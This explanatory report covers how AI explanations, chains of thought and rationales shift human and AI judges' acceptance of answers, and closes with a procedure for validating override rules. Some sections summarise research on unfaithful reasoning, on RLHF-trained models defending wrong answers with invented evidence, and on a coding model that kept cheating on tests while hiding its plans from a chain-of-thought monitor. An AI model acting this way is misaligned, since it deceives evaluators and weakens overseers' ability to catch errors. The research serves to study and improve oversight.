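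c = ½ × (z(sensitivity) + z(false-alarm rate))

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell-shaped normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of 0 is guessing. A lower c means that the overseer accepts answers more readily. (Some papers reverse the sign of c, but all the values below follow this version.)

The physician in the first section flagged 60% of wrong answers and 20% of correct ones, which gives a d′ of 1.09 and a c of −0.29. A colleague who flagged 80% and 40% would have the same d′ but a c of +0.29. She would catch more errors only because she flags more answers overall, and her flags would have a likelihood ratio of 2 instead of 3.

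In a small test, an overseer may flag all the wrong answers or none of the correct ones, which makes z infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes the usual correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of answers. Someone who flagged all 10 wrong answers would then have a sensitivity of 10.5 / 11, or 95%.

### AI judges and plausible explanations

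Developers increasingly use AI models to judge the answers of other models. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 models that accept both images and text. Each judge saw an image, a question and a proposed answer, and rated the answer on a four-point scale from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The main set contained 180 answers, 96 of them wrong, to questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to make models invent details. The researchers changed only the explanation beside each answer.

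The next table shows the results for one judge, Google's Gemma 3-12B, and counts either of the two "incorrect" ratings as a flag. Without an explanation, z(46.9%) is −0.078 and z(28.6%) is −0.565. Subtracting the second z-score from the first gives a d′ of 0.49, and averaging them gives a c of −0.32.

| Explanation | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | d′ | c | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
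| None | 46.9% | 28.6% | 0.49 | −0.32 | 1.6 |
| Plain justification | 21.9% | 10.7% | 0.47 | −1.01 | 2.0 |
| Taken from another question | 81.2% | 61.9% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 1.3 |

The plain justification barely changed how well this judge separated right from wrong, but it made the judge much readier to accept everything.

The average judge followed the same pattern. A plain justification reduced the share of wrong answers flagged from 42.4% to 29.7%, and a chain of thought reduced it to 28.6%. The share of correct answers flagged also fell, from 23.3% to about 12%. The judges' criterion clearly moved towards accepting answers, by 0.39 with justifications and 0.45 with chains of thought, but their average ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones (discriminability) did not clearly change.

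When a judge had rated a wrong answer "definitely incorrect", adding a plausible explanation led it to accept the answer 36% to 39% of the time. Explanations that used one of 41 persuasion techniques, such as threats or compliments, were no more misleading on average than plain ones.

Knowing the right answer only partly protected judges from being misled by persuasive explanations. On a separate set of easy questions, they answered 93% correctly when asked directly, but persuasive explanations reduced the share of wrong answers they flagged from 84% to 77%.

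### AI judges and mismatched explanations

Cai and colleagues also gave the judges explanations taken from other questions in the same field. A question about a chart of national income might come with an explanation of Tajikistan's disease burden. These explanations looked wrong, but because the researchers had shuffled them, how odd they looked had no bearing on whether the answer was right.

All 14 judges became more willing to reject answers. They flagged 54.0% of correct answers, up 30.7 percentage points from 23.3%, and the share of wrong answers they flagged rose by about as much, from 42.4% to 74.5%. The criterion moved by 0.95, more than twice as far as plausible explanations had moved it in the other direction, and there was again no clear change in discriminability. In a batch of 1,000 answers with 100 errors, the average judge would catch 32 more errors but also flag 276 more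 correct answers.

In real use, an explanation that belongs to another case could be a sign of a malfunction that also affects the answer. The experiment rules out that link by design, so it shows how strongly judges react to an odd explanation but not how strongly they should react.

Empty explanations, which used generic phrases about "key visual elements", had much less effect, moving the criterion only 0.08 towards rejection. Human raters found them about as incoherent as the mismatched ones, so the AI judges seem to have reacted more to details that didn't fit than to a lack of support for the answer.

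Two judges resisted the plausible explanations. Gemini 3.1 Pro responded little to any explanation, although mismatched ones raised its false-alarm rate from 9.5% to 16.7%. GPT-5.6 Luna became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when it saw a plausible explanation. It also improved with the empty text, so the content of the explanations can't be the whole reason. But plausible explanations misled Luna on a separate dataset, and mismatched ones raised its false-alarm rate from 22.6% to 59.5%.

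### Suspicion of detailed explanations

An explanation can make a judge more suspicious even when it doesn't look wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one that measured simulation precision) had five AI models check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Each recommendation either met all the user's requirements or violated one, and the reviews always included evidence of any violation. The researchers varied how much detail the assistant gave about the checks it claimed to have made.

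The models caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations, however detailed the account of the checks was. But they rejected 39% of good recommendations when given no account and 60% when given a detailed one. Their ability to tell good recommendations from bad (discriminability) hardly changed, but they became more inclined to reject (the criterion moved from 0.94 to about 1.6). The effect came mainly from three models with downloadable weights, and two Claude models barely changed. The worst-affected model, Qwen3-Next-80B, rejected up to 98% of good recommendations, with nearly the same confidence as when it correctly accepted one.

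This seems to contradict Cai and colleagues' finding that explanations made most judges more accepting. Differences between the tasks may explain why. Chen and colleagues told their models that the assistant was sometimes wrong and gave them written evidence to check, so a longer explanation contained more claims to confirm. In about 60% of the wrongful rejections, the model said it couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. Cai and colleagues' judges had to find the evidence in an image, which may have made it easier to rely on the written explanation. An organisation therefore can't assume that explanations will make its AI judge more lenient.

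### Whether a change in criterion does harm

A more lenient overseer is not necessarily a worse one. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the rule for the best criterion, which depends on the base rate and the costs. If a missed error costs as much as a false alarm, the overseer should flag an answer only when the signs she notices are at least this many times as likely with a wrong answer as with a correct one:

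(1 − base rate) / base rate

The threshold is 9 when 10% of answers are wrong and 99 when 1% are wrong, so the overseer should become more accepting as the model improves. If missing an error is ten times as bad as a false alarm, she can divide these thresholds by ten.

In Cai and colleagues' test, where more than half of the answers were wrong, plausible explanations slightly reduced the judges' average accuracy. But if a model were wrong 10% of the time, plain justifications would cause the average judge to miss about 13 more errors per 1,000 answers and raise 96 fewer false alarms. That would be an improvement unless a missed error did more than about 7.6 times as much harm as a false alarm. However, the judges became more lenient without having learned that the model was reliable, so the same text would also make them more lenient towards an unreliable model.

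### How people respond to explanations

Explanations can also make people more likely to accept an AI's answers without helping them spot errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. All of them saw an AI's verdict, which was right 75% of the time, and half also saw an explanation. Explanations reduced overrides of correct verdicts from 30.1% to 25.4% and overrides of wrong verdicts from 40.0% to 37.7%. Only the reduction for correct verdicts was statistically significant, but a direct comparison detected no difference between the two effects. Because only a quarter of the verdicts were wrong, the study could have missed a modest difference.

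The explanations improved accuracy mainly by discouraging overrides, most of which did harm. On a yes-or-no question, overriding a wrong answer always corrects it and overriding a right one always spoils it, so R and D are both 100% and the break-even precision is 50%. Only 32% of the verdicts participants overrode were wrong. Participants were 64% accurate, but would have been 75% accurate if they had accepted every verdict.

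Some participants also saw separate AI verdicts based on the photographs and on the car's specifications. When these agreed, people overrode only 25.0% of the wrong overall verdicts, compared with 37.5% when the separate verdicts were hidden. The agreement reassured them even though the AI was no more accurate in those cases. Seeing the verdicts disagree had no effect on their overrides.

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) varied the correctness of the answer and of the explanation separately. Eighty-five doctors and medical students each examined 80 chest X-rays with an AI that suggested one finding per image and was right 70% of the time. The AI gave no explanation, a heatmap, a written rationale or both, depending on the condition. Three radiologists had rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained, but these ratings did not measure how plausible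 the participants found it.

With heatmaps, participants' accuracy fell by 4.9 percentage points when a right answer came with a poor explanation or a wrong answer came with a good one. In one case, the AI correctly identified aspiration (inhaled material in the lungs) but explained it badly, and participants did worse than with no explanation. In another, the AI wrongly suggested atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), and its poor explanations helped participants notice the error.

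Written rationales were more persuasive whatever their quality. A poor rationale was less likely than a poor heatmap to dissuade participants from accepting a correct answer. But when a wrong answer came with a relatively accurate rationale, participants were 10.1 points more likely to accept it than with no explanation. They still liked written rationales best, and thought the heatmap version was less accurate than the rationale version, although every version made the same predictions.

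Wrong suggestions in this study generally had much less accurate explanations than correct ones. An inaccurate explanation was therefore a useful warning sign for any reader who could judge explanations as well as the radiologists did. The participants used this sign only partly, and least when the explanation was text.

### Rationales that change what seems plausible

An explanation can also change how plausible the answer seems. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, people rated answers to common-sense questions from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), with or without a rationale written by GPT-4o. For questions about social situations, a supporting rationale raised the average rating of wrong answers from 2.34 to 2.81 and lowered the average rating of correct answers from 4.10 to 3.84. The gap between correct and wrong answers shrank from 1.76 points to 1.03. On a second set of questions, about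 general knowledge of the world, it shrank from 1.94 to 1.05.

The paper suggests that people start to doubt an obvious answer when someone argues for it. Supporting rationales instead raised language models' ratings of both right and wrong answers. Rationales against correct answers lowered people's ratings of them by more than a point.

The smaller gap suggests that rationales can make people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, as well as change how readily they accept answers in general. The evidence is limited because the ratings without rationales came from an earlier study. Still, an overseer who doubts an answer may be reacting to a clumsy rationale for it.

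Explanations can also raise doubts about fairness. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied people who used an AI to predict occupations from short biographies. Participants overrode the AI more often when the explanation highlighted words associated with gender, whether or not the prediction was right. Such highlights may be a good reason to check the model for bias, but in this study they did not help people identify wrong predictions.

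Other readers notice an odd explanation and follow the AI anyway. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) describes ten cases in which participants accepted an incorrect AI prediction while classifying biographies. In four of them, the participant disagreed with the explanation, for example because the highlighted words seemed meaningless.

### Differences between readers

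An average can hide very different reactions. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, a University of Oxford study, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked ten clinicians to estimate fetal age from 65 ultrasound images. The clinicians first worked alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with both the estimate and an explanation that compared parts of the image with parts of earlier scans.

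The model's estimates reduced the clinicians' average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding explanations reduced it further to 14.3, but this change was not statistically significant. The effect of explanations varied by clinician, from an improvement of 7.1 days to a deterioration of 4.6. One clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Two agreed with it on every image, with or without explanations.

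Several participants found the explanations odd. One, whose error rose by 4.4 days, wrote that they "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". Another couldn't understand why some explanations referred to fetuses of completely different ages, but their error still fell by 2.8 days. The model's average error was only 9.4 days, so ignoring it because of a strange explanation was usually a mistake. Participants' age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit, although a sample of ten could reveal only very strong patterns.

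Readers also disagree about which explanations look odd. When four people rated whether Cai and colleagues' explanations read as reasoning for the answer, their agreement was 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But they gave plausible explanations an average of 4.5 out of 5, and mismatched or empty ones 1.9. Readers may therefore agree on the extreme cases and differ on the borderline ones, where the result of applying an override rule would depend on which person read the explanation.

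People may agree more when the questions are more specific. In Chen and colleagues' study, two people sorted the AI models' reasons for rejection into four defined categories, such as being unable to tell which restaurant a review described. Their agreement was 0.87, although the two studies calculated agreement differently.

Agreement among readers doesn't show that they are noticing the right thing. Three AI models agreed almost perfectly on how much persuasive rhetoric each of Cai and colleagues' 41 techniques contained, but their ratings didn't correlate with how much the techniques misled the judges. People can likewise share a preference for features that have little to do with correctness, as the quiz players did with quotation marks.

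A second reader can make flags more reliable. Suppose two physicians each flag 60% of wrong answers and 20% of correct ones, and their mistakes are independent. If an answer counts as flagged only when both physicians flag it, the share of wrong answers flagged falls to 36% and the share of correct ones falls to 4%, so the likelihood ratio rises from 3 to 9. The gain would be smaller if the same odd phrase misled both.

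### Answering first and other remedies

An overseer who reaches her own answer before reading an explanation could avoid some of its influence. Cai and colleagues tested a version of this by telling ten AI judges to work out their own answer before checking the proposed one. The judges rejected 13% more wrong answers than they did with explanations alone. Telling them to be conservative about accepting answers raised the number by 25%.

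The results varied widely. The conservative instruction raised Gemma 3-12B's rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 percentage points but lowered it by 1 point for another model, InternVL3.5-8B. The test of having judges answer first was also weak, because they could already see the explanation and could write only a one-letter verdict. A better test would hide the explanation until the judge had recorded its own answer.

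Mishra and colleagues cite earlier research on cognitive forcing, which means designing a system so that people have to think before they can accept its advice. This reduced overreliance but required more effort. Answering first does not guarantee independent judgment, though. Nicolson and colleagues' clinicians all estimated the ages on their own at least a day before they saw the model's estimates, and two of them then agreed with the model every time.

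Another option is to withhold the AI's answer. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. People who received an AI recommendation needed less evidence to say that the theme was there, but their discriminability, or ability to tell when the theme was present and when it was absent, did not change significantly. People who received tools for exploring the evidence, with no recommendation, needed about as much evidence as people without AI. They took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who received only a recommendation. Knowing more about the task improved discriminability but did not affect how much evidence people needed, so expertise may not prevent this kind of shift.

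Clearer evidence can also help. When Chen and colleagues labelled each review with the restaurant it described, the odds of rejecting a good recommendation fell by about two-thirds. Even with the labels, three of the five models rejected more good recommendations as the assistant's account became more detailed.

Adding a picture to a written rationale has had mixed results. In Kayser and colleagues' study, participants were 7.3 percentage points more accurate on wrong suggestions with a heatmap and the rationale than with the rationale alone. But when Cai and colleagues added a red box around the object that an answer named, AI judges rejected 50.3% of wrong answers, compared with 57.5% for the rationale alone. The box marked the named object even when the answer was wrong. A heatmap can show that the model focused on a different part of the image, which gives the reader a chance to catch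 the mistake.

Overseers may learn more from the AI's record on similar cases. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, participants who correctly overrode the AI had often seen two similar examples that the AI had also got wrong. Seeing one success and one failure did not seem to be enough to change participants' minds.

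## Why plausibility and correctness come apart

An expert who notices every implausible explanation will still flag correct answers and accept wrong ones if the implausibility and the errors have different causes. This can happen when an AI uses patterns that people don't recognise, when its answers are right only on familiar data, when the explanation comes from a different process than the decision, or when someone has selected or trained explanations to please readers.

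### Real patterns that people do not recognise

An image classifier can be right for reasons that no person can see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, call any measurable pattern in an image a feature. Suppose the correct label y is +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and f(x) is the strength of some feature in image x, scaled so that its average is zero. The feature is useful if

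average of y × f(x) > 0

It is also robust if the average stays above zero when someone makes the most damaging small change to each image:

average of the lowest y × f(x + change) > 0

Pointed ears are a robust sign of a cat because removing them visibly changes the picture. Other useful features are faint patterns that a tiny change can reverse.

To show that these faint patterns carry real information, the researchers built a training set that looked entirely mislabelled. They gave each photograph a new label, often chosen at random, and changed its pixels imperceptibly until an ordinary classifier assigned that label. A photograph of a dog might now be labelled "cat". A new classifier trained only on these pictures was still fairly accurate on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It could not have learned this from anything a person would recognise, because the visible content no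 longer matched the labels.

A faithful heatmap for such a classifier might look like noise even when the answer is right, so this cause mainly produces false alarms. Ilyas and colleagues warn that methods which force explanations to look meaningful to people hide some of the features the model relies on. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) notes that classifiers were less accurate on natural images when those features were removed from their training data.

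The gap between human and machine patterns may be smaller than it looks. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some of the faint patterns are closely tied to ones people recognise, while others are accidents of a particular dataset. A classifier that relies on these accidents is likely to fail on other data, but an overseer can't tell the two kinds of pattern apart by looking at a noisy heatmap.

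Experts can have similar trouble with a mathematical proof. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, all written by an internal AI model. One manuscript proves the Unique Games Conjecture. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) explains that the conjecture is, roughly, that it can be extremely hard to find even a poor approximate solution to a problem about satisfying many constraints at once.

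Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, read the manuscript that night. In messages published in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she wrote that the proof introduces "a completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction, and called it "alien craziness". She still thought a different code, which she considered natural, might lead to a proof. She also found many of the citations irrelevant or confusing, and said that nobody could read the paper without help from AI.

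The proof also has a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture, but the check doesn't depend on whether anyone finds the argument natural. An overseer who rejected the proof because it seemed strange would have discarded the correct answer to a famous problem. Moshkovitz asked an AI model to gather the paper's scattered claims about one component, which is closer to a second review than to an override.

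Jin and colleagues define plausibility as similarity to a human explanation, so a correct argument that no human would have written must score low. Such false alarms could become more common as AI models solve more problems that people have not solved.

Other manuscripts from the same release were wrong for a more ordinary reason. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. A sign error can occur in a conventional argument, so looking for bizarre constructions is a poor way to find one. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the results without a formal version "could have issues". A proof checker is therefore a much better guide to a result's correctness than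 how strange the result reads.

### Answers that are right only on familiar data

During the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported AI systems that could accurately detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that recent systems relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease. A confounding factor is something that happens to occur with the diagnosis in the data. For example, if most positive scans come from one hospital and most negative scans from another, a network can score well by recognising the hospital. The systems looked accurate on familiar data but failed when the researchers tested them at new hospitals.

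Suppose such a system always highlights a text marker at the edge of the scan. It is wrong 5% of the time at the hospital that supplied its training data and 40% of the time at a second hospital. A radiologist who flags an answer as wrong whenever the marker is highlighted will flag every answer, so her flags can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Only 5% of her flags will be correct at the first hospital, compared with 40% at the second, although the highlights look the same. She is right to suspect the system at both hospitals, but nearly all her flags at the first are false alarms about individual answers.

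DeGrave and colleagues warn that even testing on outside data isn't enough to ensure that a system relies on medically relevant signs. A second hospital may use the same text markers in the same way, so the shortcut could keep working there and fail at a third.

Shortcuts can also cause missed errors, because some of them leave nothing odd for an explanation to highlight. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes a way to find shortcuts in a dataset using "detectives", networks that each test for one possible shortcut, such as image sharpness. If a detective can tell positive scans from negative ones better than chance, the shortcut exists. The study found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public dataset that computer scientists assembled, but not in three datasets that medical professionals curated.

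Sharpness is a property of the whole image, including the lungs, so a network that relied on it could produce a heatmap centred on the lungs, and a radiologist would have no reason to object. This fits the finding by Adebayo and colleagues that heatmaps did not reliably reveal when a network depended on a blurred background.

A review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically usable AI models for COVID-19 imaging, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason. Unfamiliar data can also weaken the warning sign, as happened when the iGSM puzzles were longer than those the model had trained on.

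### The asthma rule

The best-known odd rule in medical AI is harder to classify. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home. One program in the project learned readable rules from hospital records, including that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

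The rule matched the records, though it looks backwards to a doctor because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The program could not account for the possibility that its predictions might lead hospitals to withhold this treatment.

In an invented example, 5% of patients with asthma die when they receive intensive care, compared with 11% of other patients, but 20% of the asthma patients would die if doctors sent them home. If the model's task is to predict who will die under the usual care, its rule that asthma lowers the risk of death is right, and flagging it is a false alarm. If the task is to decide who can safely stay at home, the rule is wrong, and flagging it may prevent deaths. The model's explanation and prediction are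 the same in both cases, so the overseer has to decide what counts as an error before she can judge whether she was right to flag the rule.

The project's most accurate model was a neural network, which didn't state any rules. The researchers chose a less accurate model that they could read over using the network on patients, because the network had probably learned the same pattern about asthma and might have learned others that nobody knew to look for. Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate readable model on the same data. It also learned the asthma pattern, but doctors could see it and remove it. In a neural network, that dangerous pattern might have gone unnoticed, especially if the network had given plausible explanations for its predictions.

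### Explanations produced separately from the decision

An explanation may have little connection to the process that produced the answer. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) showed this in early chatbots. In one experiment, the prompt included worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). In another, the prompt suggested a particular answer. Such cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, but the models' explanations almost never mentioned the cues and instead gave other reasons, which often sounded sensible.

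Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's did 39% of the time. If the hint is wrong, an overseer who reads only the chain of thought may see an ordinary argument for a wrong answer.

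Planted hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for similar behaviour without them. The study used 4,834 pairs of questions, such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", where the correct answer to one is always yes and to the other no. Fifteen models each answered every question ten times.

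In one pair, the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no, with the explanation that India is in the northern hemisphere. They then asked whether the salt flat is south of the river. The correct answer is yes, but the model often answered no, with the explanation that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Over 200 attempts at each question, it answered no to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63% of the time.

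Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- Accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- The model leaned towards yes or towards no by at least 5 percentage points across similar questions.
- The question it did worse on was the one where this bias pointed to the wrong answer.

GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.5% of pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget had the lowest, at 0.04% (two pairs). The method ignores wrong answers that don't follow the pattern, so these are not error rates.

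The researchers suspect that the models were biased towards one answer and then constructed reasons for it. They support this with the finding that a model's internal state partly revealed the bias before the reasoning began. But they acknowledge that the wording of a question might instead affect which facts the model recalls. In a typical model, about half of the unfaithful pairs used the same argument with different facts, such as two release dates for the same film. An overseer could catch some of these by looking up the facts. In about 18% of the unfaithful pairs, the model changed only its argument, so the overseer would do better to ask the question the other way round.

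The same paper also reports the opposite problem, a right answer with bad reasoning. In one problem from the Putnam competition, a difficult mathematics contest for university students, the task is to find the positive whole numbers n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried a single set of values for n = 2, which failed, and then claimed that a "careful examination" had ruled out every n from 2 upwards. It had shown no such examination, but its answer, n = 1, was correct. When the researchers had models solve such problems again, 65% of the new attempts contained an illogical shortcut, compared with a baseline of 18.8%, which suggests that models are more likely to take these shortcuts on certain problems.

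Separate explanations therefore cause both false alarms and missed errors. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is often more useful for discounting an unreliable answer than for confirming a correct one. Their results on comparison questions support the warning against using it to confirm answers. Their Putnam results don't show that it helps identify unreliable answers, because the researchers kept only correct answers. An overseer who rejected an answer because of any shortcut they found would have rejected a correct answer.

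Newer research has moved further from planted hints. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites evidence that a model's faithfulness varies with the task and the structure of the reasoning. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses counterfactual experiments, in which researchers change something in the input and observe whether the model's behaviour changes. It found that some chains of thought gave the wrong cause for a decision. Others gave no false cause but left out something important, so a reader could not have predicted the model's action. In tests on Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched on, interpretability tools that examine a model's internal activity did no better than reading the transcript.

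Researchers disagree about why written reasoning improves answers if it can be this unreliable. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati compares it to mumbling to jog one's memory. On this view, the words help the model retrieve a good answer, and it hardly matters whether they form a valid argument. In the same essay, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says the company's model reasons as a human would. The reason may differ between models and tasks, so an overseer can't use either view alone to judge how far to trust an odd step in a particular trace.

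### Explanations selected or trained to please

Developers often treat plausible explanations as good ones. Jin and colleagues cite a review of new explanation methods in which plausibility was the most common criterion, used by 62 of the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation. They argue that this practice makes misleading explanations more common.

Their argument starts with an AI that is right 90% of the time. A hospital compares several otherwise equally good explanation methods and picks the one that gives the most plausible explanations. Doctors now accept the AI's answer in an extra 5% of cases. If the method makes explanations more plausible whether or not the answer is right, 10% of the newly accepted answers will be wrong. Doctors will therefore accept wrong answers in an extra 10% × 5% = 0.5% of cases, or 5 in every 1,000.

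The hospital's decisions could still improve in this example. Of the 50 additional AI answers the doctors accept per 1,000 cases, 45 are correct, so accepting them improves the result if the doctors would have been right less than 90% of the time on those cases. The harm is that an implausible explanation becomes a weaker warning of a wrong answer. Suppose the physician from the first section, who flags 60% of wrong answers and 20% of correct ones, reviews 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. The table compares her original flags with her flags after each of two invented changes in the explanations.

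| Explanations | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Likelihood ratio | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 3 | 25% |
| Half of the odd ones now look fine, whether the answer is right or wrong | 30 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 3 | 25% |
| The same, but two-thirds of those with wrong answers now look fine | 20 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 2 | 18% |

In the second row, each remaining flag is as informative as before, but she misses 70 errors instead of 40. In the third row, she misses 80 errors and her flags are also less reliable. Selecting for plausibility reduces false alarms but increases missed errors. It does the most damage when it increases the plausibility of explanations for wrong answers more than for right ones.

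Jin and colleagues also give some evidence that plausibility affects doctors' decisions. Physicians using an AI to grade brain tumours rated its explanations from 0 to 10. The average was 6.45 when their final decision agreed with the AI and 3.82 when it didn't. After adjusting for how easy each case was, they estimated that a plausible explanation raised agreement from 77% to 94%. Some of this difference may arise because doctors who already agree with an answer find its explanation more convincing.

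Training can make a model's wrong answers more convincing. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for responses that people are likely to approve of. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people with limited time judge a model's work before and after this training. After training, people approved of more answers, but the model was no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and 18 points on programming problems. On the reading questions, the model learned to defend wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence.

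An overseer who caught 60% of errors would catch only 36% after a fall of 24 points. The experiment is closer to the third row of the table than the second, because the model learned to make its wrong answers more convincing. People with more time might have caught more errors.

Punishing suspicious reasoning can have a similar effect. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) trained a coding model whose chain of thought sometimes included plans to cheat on tests. When they added a strong penalty for such plans, the model learned to leave these plans out of its chain of thought but continued to cheat.

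### When an odd explanation should predict an error

An odd explanation should be most strongly linked to a wrong answer when the model needs the written steps to do the task, the reader knows the domain, and nothing rewards the model for sounding plausible.

If a model can't reach an answer without its written working, a faulty step must affect the answer unless something, such as a later correction, makes it harmless. If the model can reach the answer anyway, the working may have little effect on it. Developers can test this by removing or changing steps and checking whether the answer changes. The Quanta essay describes a 2025 study in which 30% to 60% of the reasoning steps had minimal effect on answers to mathematics questions, so even a task that seems to need working may not need every step. Models may also come to need written working less often, since the UK AI Security Institute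 reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

The reader must also be able to tell an unfamiliar step from a wrong one, and general expertise may not be enough for this. Moshkovitz knew the field as well as almost anyone, but the central construction of the Unique Games proof was new to everybody. A reader in that position can say that a step is strange without knowing whether it is wrong.

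The third condition depends on decisions that overseers rarely see. OpenAI has committed to not applying training pressure directly to the chains of thought of its frontier reasoning models. It warns in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* that such pressure could make the chains of thought less useful for monitoring. But most overseers don't read the raw chain of thought. According to the Quanta essay, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publicly reveal it. A user may instead see a rewritten summary or a rationale in the final response, and a commitment about the chain of thought doesn't rule out training either of these with rewards for pleasing text.

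The asthma rule met all three conditions: it was part of the calculation, doctors knew how asthma affects pneumonia, and nobody had rewarded the program for sounding sensible. The doctors' suspicion of the rule pointed to a real danger, but anyone who checked that suspicion only against the hospital's death records would have counted it as a false alarm.

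## How to validate an override rule

An override rule specifies which explanations an overseer should flag and what she should do next. Suppose the hospital that uses the ECG model from the first section is considering such a rule. Whenever an explanation misreads the recording, the physician would send the diagnosis to a cardiologist, who could keep it or change it. The hospital can't borrow a likelihood ratio from someone else's study, because these ratios vary so much between settings. A faulty trace multiplied the odds of error by 120 on short iGSM puzzles but only by 3 on longer ones. The hospital has to test the rule on its own cases, in this order:

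1. Write down what counts as a flag.
2. Fix what happens after a flag.
3. Run the rule silently, recording flags without acting on them.
4. Find out which diagnoses were right, including some that nobody flagged.
5. Estimate how well the flags separate wrong diagnoses from right ones, and whether they add anything to other warning signs.
6. Try the rule on real decisions and compare the results with ordinary practice.

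The same steps apply if the physician replaces the diagnosis herself.

### Writing the rule and running it silently

An override rule needs a rubric that lists faults two people could both find, such as a wave that the explanation mentions but the recording lacks, or a diagnosis that contradicts the explanation. "Looks odd" is too vague to test because each physician will apply it differently. The rubric should also state what counts as an error, which can depend on how doctors use the prediction, as with the asthma rule.

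Two physicians can then apply the draft separately to the same old cases. Raw agreement is a poor measure of success when flags are rare. If each physician flags 11.6% of diagnoses at random, they will still agree about 80% of the time, mostly on diagnoses that neither flagged. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the physicians agree on 90% of cases, kappa is (0.90 − 0.795) / (1 − 0.795), or 0.51, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. They should discuss the cases they disagreed on, rewrite the rubric and try again on new cases.

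A rubric that works in one field may fail in another. Ren and colleagues compared the shortcuts flagged by their first AI auditor with experts' judgments. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.62 in mathematics but 0.16 in chemistry.

The hospital should choose the response to a flag before it sees any results, because the response determines the required precision (the D / (R + D) rule). Otherwise, it could try several responses on the same data and keep whichever looked best.

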